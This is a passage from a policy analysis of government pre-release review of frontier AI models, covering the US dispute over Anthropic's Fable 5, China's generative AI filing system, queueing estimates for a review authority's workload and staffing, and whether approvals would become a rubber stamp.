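Anthropic's dispute with the administration makes its case even harder to generalise from. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge, quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), found that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. A divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case in September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling concerned the export controls, and the dispute doesn't prove that Lutnick acted in bad faith, but the government might have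 phoned a company it was on better terms with and given it a week to fix the problem.

### Was this licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest argument that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. The centre's Adam Conner argues that officials can now influence which models come out, when, and who gets them first. Conner thinks no developer can treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Conner worries most about favouritism. Because the framework is secret, a president could in theory give one party's campaign staff early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other's.

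Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But Conner objects to a president having this power without rules or oversight. The administration still hadn't published the framework in October, when Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions*.

Critics with different politics use similar language. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system "informal" licensing with no consistent rules. Transformer, which is sympathetic to government oversight of dangerous models, called it the worst version of a licensing regime because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

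When Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide on the timing and scope of releases, according to Axios. The White House also said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

That denial can't apply to Anthropic's case. Lutnick's letter explicitly imposed a licence requirement, backed by a threat of criminal and civil penalties. Members of Congress described it the same way six days later in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). This was licensing, but it applied to only two named models for 18 days, far from a standing rule for the industry.

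OpenAI's case is less clear. No law made the company wait, as the White House correctly says, but OpenAI changed its plans for an open launch at officials' request, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's best models offline, which amounts to informal consent. The threat of similar treatment may not have been the only reason. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and OpenAI said it saw the limited preview as the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

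Whether this counts as licensing depends largely on what happens when a developer refuses a government request. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, and the government banned foreigners from using its models. The case for calling this licensing would be much weaker if another developer refused a request and released its model without penalty.

The dispute is about both whether the government should be able to stop a release and what should justify doing so. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials should have the power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It objected that one narrow jailbreak was not enough to justify a recall, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new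 frontier models.

### What existing law allows

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied on two export provisions. One concerns products that might reach military intelligence users in listed countries, such as Russia and China. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that private letters imposing a licence requirement are fairly common for chip exports, but that this letter was unprecedented in its breadth. It covered foreigners from every country, although the first provision applies only to a short list of countries.

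The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, without ever seeing the model's code or weights, the numbers that make up the model. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this isn't a release, because the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

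The government could answer that a rival can train a copy of a model on its replies to huge numbers of questions. The essay responds that people can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules still don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the US as an export.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's position more plausible. Some answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build something like a cyberattack tool. But that would justify blocking only those answers. To ban all foreign access, officials would need to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, because the controls hadn't traditionally covered it.

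Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, asked a judge on 23 June to strike down the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, so a court may never rule on it.

Even if the courts accepted the theory, export law would be a poor basis for approving every model, because it only restricts access by foreigners. The letter worked as a total ban because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, including those who would use the model to commit crimes.

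Executive Order 14409 doesn't give officials the power to require licences either. They can't read its testing section as authorising a licence requirement, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. Lutnick used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission therefore overstated the order's effect by saying that it bars mandatory licensing.

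A lasting approval system would almost certainly need an act of Congress. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which favours approval before release, bases this conclusion on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great political or economic importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. Mark and Scher find no agency with clear authority over frontier models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can write voluntary standards but can't enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for the reporting rule, exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence and is poorly suited to holding back a product.

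Congress would also have to let the agency move quickly. Under ordinary procedure, a major new rule can take up to eight months, not counting drafting: 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and another 90 days in a second review. If the agency set its danger thresholds this way, OpenAI and Anthropic could each release about three new flagships before a revised threshold took effect. Congress can shorten or waive these steps, and Mark and Scher argue that it should exempt the agency from White House review.

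Free-speech law could also shape the system. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the First Amendment protects a language model's output. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as the speech of the person using the model, though probably not to protect the weights. If they are right, requiring a licence to release a model would be a prior restraint, meaning a rule that people must get official permission before speaking. Courts accept such rules when the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. A court wouldn't require these protections if it found the rule neutral about content, but that would be hard to argue for a test of whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon.

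Neither of the June holds would do well by these measures. Officials published no standards and set no deadline for a decision. Three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic was under a ban and, by its own account, had been given only verbal evidence of the reason.

The last of the four protections would also limit how closely Congress could copy drug law. Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company, but this protection would require the government to show why a model should stay off the market. The two might be compatible if the developer had to supply the test results and the agency had to give reasons for refusing approval.

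Rasser proposes a law along these lines, with a 30-day review before release, written findings and a right to go to court. Restrictions would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. Developers would then know the latest date for an answer, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the agency ran out of time.

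## What does China's registration of each AI model show?

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had passed the review China requires before a company offers one to the public. CAISI, by comparison, had completed about 40 evaluations by May. China therefore offers the best available evidence on reviewing AI products in large numbers. But its reviewers look mainly for banned content, and there is little public information about how long they take or how many applicants they turn away.

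### Who has to file

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the registration system under interim rules that took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The rules don't define that phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice it covers every AI service open to the public, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces, wherever the model was built.

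Companies usually have to file twice, which *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls a "dual filing" requirement. The algorithm filing dates from 2022 rules on recommendation systems and is largely a formality. The generative AI filing is more demanding because officials test the product. Officials developed this filing in practice before any law described it, according to spring 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers reported in Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

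### From the provincial office to the national list

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in that southern city, gives the clearest official account of the steps. A company gets a form from the provincial internet office, tests its own model and writes a safety assessment report. It submits the report with its service agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions. It also provides two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters and one without. Developers often give CAISI similar access.

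The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, it tells the company what to fix, and the company tries again. Once it is satisfied, it passes the case to the national regulator, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical assessment. A company that passes gets a filing number to display on its product, while one that fails at the national stage has to start a new filing.

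Practice may vary between provinces. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran tests themselves, while others said the offices only forwarded the paperwork. Several lawyers had heard that the regulator hired outside agencies to do the testing.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Sheehan's description fits the two-stage procedure better, because if officials do nothing, the company has no number and can't lawfully launch. Pi and colleagues list the penalties for launching anyway, from forced removal and fines to criminal liability in extreme cases. China therefore has something close to pre-approval for public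 services, although officials call it filing.

### What the reviewers test

Since November 2025 the main benchmark has been a national standard, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues say companies have to meet it in practice. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

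The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. It bars developers from training on a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks before any filter is applied. The model must also refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, which discourages developers from passing by making it refuse everything sensitive.

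Most of this concerns content. The interim rules, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, forbid services to generate material that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism, or is violent, obscene or false. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* describes the 2024 draft standard as addressing some cybersecurity concerns but aimed primarily at content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The final version adds more on privacy and copyright, and instructs developers to check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

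A 90 per cent pass rate is reasonable for offensive text, because filters can catch much of the rest and one bad answer usually does limited harm. It would be too low for help with weapons or hacking, where a single complete answer could be enough to cause serious harm. A frontier authority could also publish a pass mark, but it would need different tests and a much higher mark.

### Filings by date

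The regulator now announces new filings every two months. Cui (2025) took the earliest totals from the regulator's annual report. Later totals come from notices relayed by Digital Policy Alert, Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), MLex (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The most recent totals are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). "Registered" refers to a lighter procedure for products that call a model already on the list.

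| Date | Services filed, cumulative | Products registered, cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | – |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The number of services completing filing nearly tripled during 2026, from 48 in January and February to 133 in September and October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). At the autumn rate, the high count of 60 cases a year from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would take less than a month.

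That comparison makes the Chinese system look better than it is, because most filings are for products nothing like a new flagship model. The companies that filed in the spring of 2025 included a parcel delivery firm and a maker of phones and cars. Local governments also pay companies to file. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, by Cui, Fan and colleagues, lists dozens of these schemes, many of which pay 500,000 to 1 million yuan for a successful filing. Some companies may therefore file products they would otherwise have kept internal or never built.

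The work is also spread unevenly, with Beijing accounting for 30 per cent of all filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024, when the total was under 200, that the regulator was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the full process for riskier models. The total has since grown more than sixfold, which could mean the regulator has become more efficient, hired more testers or started checking less. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions, though they did not measure this.

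### How long it takes and how many fail

There is little evidence on how long the process takes. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, estimates three to six months for a filing and two to three months for a registration. The regulator's notices give totals for completed cases but no waiting times, so they can't confirm this estimate. The Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for either the provincial or the national stage.

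Apple's is the best-known long wait, but it is hard to interpret. In November 2024 a senior official at the regulator said that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" if they brought their own models, and a simple one if they used Chinese models that already had approval, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). The Beijing News' *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) listed Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, among seven newly filed phone services in July 2026. Three months later, nearly two years after its launch elsewhere, it still hadn't reached users in mainland China, according to Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026). Without the date of Apple's application, nobody can tell how much of that time was official review and how much went to finding a Chinese partner.

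Refusals are even harder to count, because the government publishes only successes. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can adjust the model and apply again, though some may repeat this process for a long time. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 per cent of the country's 305 models had been registered. The rest weren't necessarily refused, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned to offer a public service.

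### The lighter route for products built on a filed model

A company that calls a filed model through an API can register its product with the local internet office, without a national review. According to the Guangzhou guide, it doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report. Once the product is live, the company must display the name and number of the filed model it uses.

Whether a company can register or needs a full filing depends mostly on who controls the model, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market. For example, a travel company that sends customers' questions to a filed model and adds its own instructions can probably register. It needs a full filing if it downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, or if it retrains any model on its booking records.

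This tiered system is in operation, and companies use it heavily. In September and October 2026, 224 products completed registration, compared with 133 full filings. Officials can also sort cases quickly, because it is easier to establish who runs a model than how dangerous it is.

But the light route would do little to help an authority that reviews frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their own models, so nearly all their releases would go into the heavy tier under the Chinese test. The light route would mainly spare the thousands of businesses that build products on those models from heavier review. Even for those products, the base model's review may miss risks that come from new tools.

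### Updates, and the pace of Chinese releases

Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, according to Pi and colleagues. The national standard suggests that developers retest a model after they optimise, update or upgrade it. New uses can require further approval. Apple's service completed filing for tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

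Few updates appear in the public record, however. The regulator's notice for September and October listed 133 new filings and one changed filing, and Yicai's reports on the notices for the previous four months mention no changes. Local offices may handle changes that never reach the national notices. But if every new version went through a public filing, the notices would surely list more than one change in two months across more than 1,100 services.

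Counting entries in the algorithm register doesn't show how many versions a developer has released. DeepSeek, for example, released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and had published revised versions of both by the end of May. When Pi and colleagues examined the register in November 2025, they found only two DeepSeek entries, the earlier from June 2024. The register is separate from the list of filed generative AI services, so this doesn't prove that officials never tested the new models.

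For the same reason, the lists can't give a Chinese release rate to compare with the median gap of three to four weeks at the American companies. DeepSeek's four releases in about five months suggest a similar pace, and CSET describes "rapid model iteration" across the Chinese industry. Filing hasn't stopped Chinese developers from releasing often. It may still slow them, but nobody knows how fast they would release without it, and limited access to advanced chips could also be holding them back. If a full review takes three to six months, as estimated, they could hardly keep up this pace while waiting for one on each version. The most likely explanation is that they release many updates under an existing filing or outside the system.

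### What the rules leave out

The rules apply only to services offered to the public in China. *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023) explains that an earlier draft was less clear about research and internal use, and that the final text expressly excludes both. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and use it inside the company without filing. It can also launch abroad first, which Bit Wise thought some companies might do while they waited.

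Models with downloadable weights seem to fall into a similar gap. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) found that the rules didn't appear to target open-source models specifically. Anyone who offers such a model to the Chinese public has to file, but by then its developer can no longer recall the weights. A content regulator can tolerate this because it is mainly concerned with what Chinese users see, but the gap would be serious for an authority worried about cyberattacks.

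The system also does little to assess what a model can do by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates its reach over outputs as very strong and its reach over AI agents as nil. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues, however, that the existing assessments could be extended to more severe threats. The test accounts and the two levels of review could be used for this. It would be harder to find people who can judge a model's hacking or biology skills and give them enough time with each model.

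Chinese officials also police AI products after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, they took action against more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is almost nine times the number of services and products that had completed filing or registration by the end of June. Many of the rule-breaking products may never have been submitted for review, so the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers missed a problem.

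## Would review of every model become a bottleneck?

Two teams could give every new flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a 30-day review, and most models would hardly have to wait for their review to start. A ten-month review of every documented version would put about 50 models under review at once, more than the number of staff at CAISI. Most of the harm opponents predict would be small with the short review but serious with the long one.

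### How many models would be under review at once

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives the average number of items in a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking over the long run:

L = λW

Here λ (lambda) is the average number of arrivals per day, W is the average number of days each item stays, and L is the average number of items present. A clinic that receives ten patients an hour and keeps each for half an hour has five patients in the building on average.

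At the low count of 15 flagships a year, 0.041 models arrive per day. If each review takes 30 days, the authority has 1.2 models under review on average. The table shows the same calculation for other review lengths and for the high count of 60 cases a year.

| Length of review | Models under review at once, 15 cases a year | Models under review at once, 60 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 | 2.3 |
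| 30 days | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 50 days | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| 90 days | 3.7 | 14.8 |
| 139 days | 5.7 | 22.8 |
| 10 months | 12.5 | 50 |

Three of these lengths come from the argument over Executive Order 14409. The leaked draft gave officials up to 90 days with a model and the signed order gives them 30, while some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The others come from the FDA: 50 days for its fastest recent drug reviews, 139 days for the average 510(k), and ten months as its goal for a standard drug review.

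The review load grows in proportion to the number of companies covered. In Keenable's tally, ten developers together were releasing models at a rate of about 94 a year in early 2026. At that rate, about eight models would be under review at once if each review took 30 days, and about 78 if each took ten months.

The figures in the table hold only if a team is free to start on each model the day it arrives. Any time a model spends waiting counts towards W and increases the number of models in the system.

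### Why a nearly full schedule leads to long waits

An authority that reviews 15 flagships a year for 30 days each needs more than one team, because 1.2 models are under review on average. With one team, the backlog would grow every year. An authority with just enough staff to cover the average would also have long queues, because reviewers can't carry idle hours from a quiet month into a busy one.

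Queueing theory gives the average wait for a single review team when submissions arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length. If the team is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before a review starts is the average review length multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ). The wait is one review length when the team is busy half the time, four at 80 per cent, nine at 90 per cent and nineteen at 95 per cent.

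Real launches aren't quite random, so the actual calendar is a useful check. Suppose the authority had received each of the past year's 15 flagships on its launch date, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and had reviewed them in order.

| Teams | Days per review | Share of the year busy | Average wait before review starts | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 41% | 2 days | 12 days |
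| 1 | 20 | 82% | 7 days | 32 days |
| 1 | 24 | 99% | 13 days | 43 days |
| 1 | 30 | More than 100% | 43 days | 105 days |
| 2 | 30 | 62% | 2 days | 22 days |

These waits are shorter than those from the formula because each company spaces out its own flagships, every review here takes the same time, and the queue starts empty. Still, a second team cuts the average wait for a 30-day review from 43 days to two, and 12 of the 15 models wouldn't wait at all.

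The longest waits are all for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November, just after Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. If reviews took 30 days, OpenAI would get its decision on 1 April 2027 with one review team, or on 8 January 2027 with two.

A broader rule would face worse clusters of releases. Epoch AI lists 12 new models from eight developers between 8 and 31 July 2026, with five of the models released in the first two days. At 60 cases a year, 30-day reviews would keep almost five teams fully occupied. The authority would need about eight teams to have as much slack as the two teams in the table.

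### Who would do the reviews

CAISI has about 30 staff, who also write standards and assess foreign models. Even if they all worked only on reviews, eight teams would have fewer than four people each. Two teams would have about 15 each, which looks workable, though CAISI's other work would reduce that number.

CAISI's budget is small too. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts its funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. Both estimates cover the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which include running evaluations but not deciding whether a model may be released. An approval authority would also need lawyers and people to handle appeals.

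The British institute, AISI, is much larger, with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* calculates that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), though the announcement didn't include a timeframe.

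AISI's record gives a rough idea of how many models such a body can test. It tested over 30 frontier systems in two years, according to a Longterm Wiki summary of its 2025 review. That is about 15 a year, the same as the low count of flagships. AISI did not have to reach a formal decision on each model, but its staff were also doing a great deal of research.

The FDA's drug programme is much larger, with thousands of staff and more than $1 billion a year in fees from drug makers. That is over $6 million for each of the 157 applications it received in fiscal year 2025. CAISI's whole budget comes to $1 million per flagship at the low count, or $250,000 per case at the high one. The comparison is rough, since the FDA's fees also pay for work on thousands of supplements and for advice to companies before they apply.

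IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. If each 30-day review needed ten people, eight teams would cost $28 million a year before computing and management. That happens to be the amount the administration has requested for all of CAISI's work in fiscal year 2027, up from $11 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). On the same assumption, ten-month reviews of 60 cases a year would need 500 people and cost $175 million. A long review probably wouldn't occupy all ten people throughout, so $175 million is an upper limit.

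Congress may provide less than the administration asked for. According to Transformer, a House bill would authorise $20 million for CAISI, the most a spending ceiling allowed, while a separate draft proposed $100 million. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote that draft, thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Money also doesn't help much if staff keep leaving. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes other departures and says the centre had no permanent leader in November. An authority that lost two senior testers from its ten-person teams in a busy autumn would have a backlog whatever its budget.

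### How far AI moves during a review

METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a success rate of 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, measured mostly on software tasks. On a second measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

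| Length of review | Doublings in task length | Growth in task length | Rise in Epoch AI's record score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.2 points |
| 50 days | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.9 points |
| 139 days | 1.3 | 2.4 times | 5.3 points |
| 10 months | 2.8 | 6.9 times | 11.7 points |

If the best model could do eight-hour tasks when its review began, the trend implies that the best model 30 days later could do tasks of nearly ten hours, and the best model ten months later could do tasks of about 55 hours.

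A 30-day delay is hard to detect on Epoch AI's index because the difference between a new model and one 30 days older would often fall within the margin of error. For GPT-5.6 Sol's score, that margin is more than two points either way.

A ten-month review, however, would have delayed GPT-5's public release from 7 August 2025 to 7 June 2026, two days before Fable 5 came out with a score 12 points higher. Nine days after that delayed release date, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download. It scored 152, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

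The doubling time seems fairly solid as a description of METR's data. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so a ten-month review would span between 2.5 and 3.1 doublings. The task lengths were much less certain.

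Benchmark growth is a less certain measure of what users lose by waiting. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, customers would lose less real work to a delay than the table suggests.

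On the other hand, progress may be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.) If progress keeps accelerating, a review period fixed by statute would hold back more progress each year, because models would improve more in the same number of days.

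### Losing ground to open models

An American authority can't hold back a model whose weights a foreign company has put online. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, four days after the government forced Fable 5 off the market, and American testers assessed it after its release, according to NIST.

Evidence on open models helps show how long a review could last before this became a serious problem. In tests of hacking skill, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another open Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3.

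A 30-day review would use up a quarter of a four-month lead, and one as long as the average 510(k) review would use up all of it. With a ten-month review, criminals could be using an open model as good at hacking as the closed one still waiting for approval.

This may overstate the danger somewhat. Open developers can train on closed models' answers, so delaying a closed model's release could slow its imitators too. Customers also care about more than hacking skill. GLM-5.2 scored ten points below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's general index, so a business that switched to it in June would have given up about nine months of progress.

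### Late tools for defenders

Executive Order 14409 is meant to get the best models to defenders early. BGR points out that the order directs officials to get covered frontier models to other agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

A review queue could delay defenders' access to new models, but defenders already lack access for other reasons. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting America's critical infrastructure, still did not have access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release in April 2026. No approval rule caused that delay.

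How much a review delays defenders depends on which release needs approval. If the rule covers only general release, a developer can give hospitals and banks a model while officials are still testing it. If it covers the first release to any outsider, hospitals and banks have to wait with everyone else. Allowing a limited release during the review would remove most of this delay, but officials would have to trust the recipients with a model that was still being tested.

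### Lost sales and the advantage of size

A delay hurts a developer less than it first appears if every model waits equally long. If OpenAI finished a flagship every 75 days and each spent 30 days in review, customers would get each model 30 days later, but each flagship would still be the company's best product for 75 days. If rivals waited just as long, no developer would gain an advantage.

Uneven waits are more harmful than predictable ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, a day before Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon. In the one-team example with 30-day reviews, Anthropic would get its decision 30 days before Google because it had submitted its model a day earlier. Companies would have a strong reason to submit unfinished models to hold a place, which would make the queue longer. A predictable 30-day wait would probably do less commercial damage than one that averaged 20 days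 but sometimes reached 80.

The argument that mandatory review favors large firms rests mostly on fixed costs. OpenAI could afford to keep technical experts in Washington during the talks over GPT-5.6. A developer with several models on sale also has income while the next one waits for approval, whereas a start-up with one model may have none. ABC News reports that OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The motive could be to get quick, competent reviews, or to entrench a requirement that smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

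However, a rule limited to models near the frontier would spare many small developers. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released two models in July, and the better one scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, 12 points below the record. Such a company would face the rule only once it caught up, and by then it would presumably have raised a lot more money. A rule covering every general-purpose model would apply to it much sooner.

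### Starting early and releasing less often

A review that starts during training delays the finished model less. If officials began a 30-day review on a checkpoint 20 days before training ended, the review would delay the finished model by only 10 days.

Starting reviews before models are finished shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the work. Each review would still take 30 days, so by Little's law the average number of models under review would stay the same, and repeating tests on the final versions would raise that number. Some work also can't start early. Testers can measure hacking skill on a checkpoint, but they can't check the final safeguards until the developer has built them.

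Developers could also release models less often. OpenAI launched models on three dates in September, and it might well have combined some of those launches if each had needed approval. Halving the number of releases would halve the reviewers' workload, and users might hardly notice, since the improvement from one model to the next can be small. Fable 5, for example, beat the previous record on Epoch AI's index by less than a point.

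However, each release would then be a bigger jump, with more new behaviour for testers to examine at once. Sorting models by risk would also cut the load, because most would get much shorter reviews.

### Paying for spare reviewers

Fees could pay for the staff. The FDA charged about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025 for a drug application with clinical data, and it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Charging the same fee for 15 flagship models a year would raise about $65 million, about three-quarters of IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISI. The fee would be a minor expense for a company training frontier models, but Congress would have to authorise it.

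Fee income would also have to cover reviewers' time between reviews, since spare capacity keeps the queue short. Reviewers could use that time to build tests that can run for years before needing major updates, which IFP expects to be much of CAISI's early technical work.

Hiring would take longer than collecting the money. In its estimate, IFP assumes a midpoint salary of $195,200 for technical staff and says senior researchers would need to be paid more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows. The same people could instead work for the developers they would be reviewing.

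### When delay is the aim

Some people think slower releases would be good in themselves. Mowshowitz expects rapid self-improvement by AI to go badly, probably killing everyone, and writes that society could stop the labs or the labs could choose to stop. Anyone who agrees with him would see a ten-month review queue as an advantage.

Delay also has the more modest benefit of giving testers time to find weaknesses and developers time to fix them. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer. Extra weeks also let software makers patch flaws before attackers get a tool that can find them.

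The harm a delay prevents is difficult to measure. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Fable 5's launch. That suggests the release didn't cause a large increase in everyday cybercrime, so a longer delay might not have prevented much of it. But a poll of adults would miss most attacks on companies, and it provides almost no evidence about rare disasters, which supporters of approval fear most.

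A release queue is also a clumsy way to slow AI development. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research inside the company, and a rule about release wouldn't stop that. Developers would keep using their newest models to build the next ones while the public waited for older ones. Lost sales might leave developers less money for training, but the gap between what they have and what everyone else can see would grow. Slowing development itself would require a rule that covers training or internal deployment.

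## Would approval become a rubber stamp?

A rubber stamp is an approval that an authority would have given whatever its review found. An authority trying to avoid a queue of AI models could easily start giving such approvals, because reviewers rely heavily on what developers show them and rarely have a fixed result that would stop a release. Some evidence from drug regulation, though disputed, suggests that deadlines lead to worse approvals.

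### Why a low refusal rate proves little

Suppose ten developers each finish a model, and three of the models would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. If the developers expect a strict authority to test for this, they will run similar tests first, repair the three models and submit ten safe ones. The authority then approves all ten. An authority that approved every model without reading the submissions would have the same refusal rate of zero, but the three dangerous models would be released unrepaired.

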